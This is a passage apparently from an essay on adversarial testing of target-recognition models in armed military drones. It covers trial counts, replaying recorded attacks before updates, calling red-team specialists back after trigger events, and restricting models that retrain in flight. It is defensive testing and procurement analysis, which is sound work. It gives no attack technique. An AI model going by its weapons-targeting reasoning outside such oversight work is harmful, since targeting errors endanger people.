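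Full retesting can't keep up with that. If each outdoor trial takes ten minutes, the 59 trials needed to show an attack rate below 5% take almost ten hours, about as long as the retraining. The 299 trials needed for a rate below 1% take about 50 hours. An army that required these trials for every version would have less time to use its drones, and would keep a model with a known weakness in service until testing finished.

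A more practical rule would separate small updates from large ones. Before each update, the unit could replay a library of recorded attacks through the compressed model on the chip the aircraft will use, and reject any version that did worse than the last. Replay is quick and would catch the return of an old weakness, but it can't find a new one because the library contains only known attacks. Specialists would still have to design new attacks from time to time.

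Buyers should call the specialists back after specific events rather than on fixed dates. These events are a new source of training data, a different camera or chip, the loss of a drone where the enemy could recover it, and an unexplained rise in missed targets. The contract should list them and specify who pays, since a supplier that has already sold the drones has little reason to look for their weaknesses. Each test report should also identify the exact model version, chip and camera, so that a unit can check whether the result still applies to its own drones.

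When a model retrains in flight, nobody can test the new version before it goes into use, so the safest approach is to limit what the model can make the vehicle do. The rangefinder rule described earlier doesn't depend on the detector, so it stays valid however often the detector changes. There is no such simple rule for recognising a target, so an armed drone should use only tested versions of the model.
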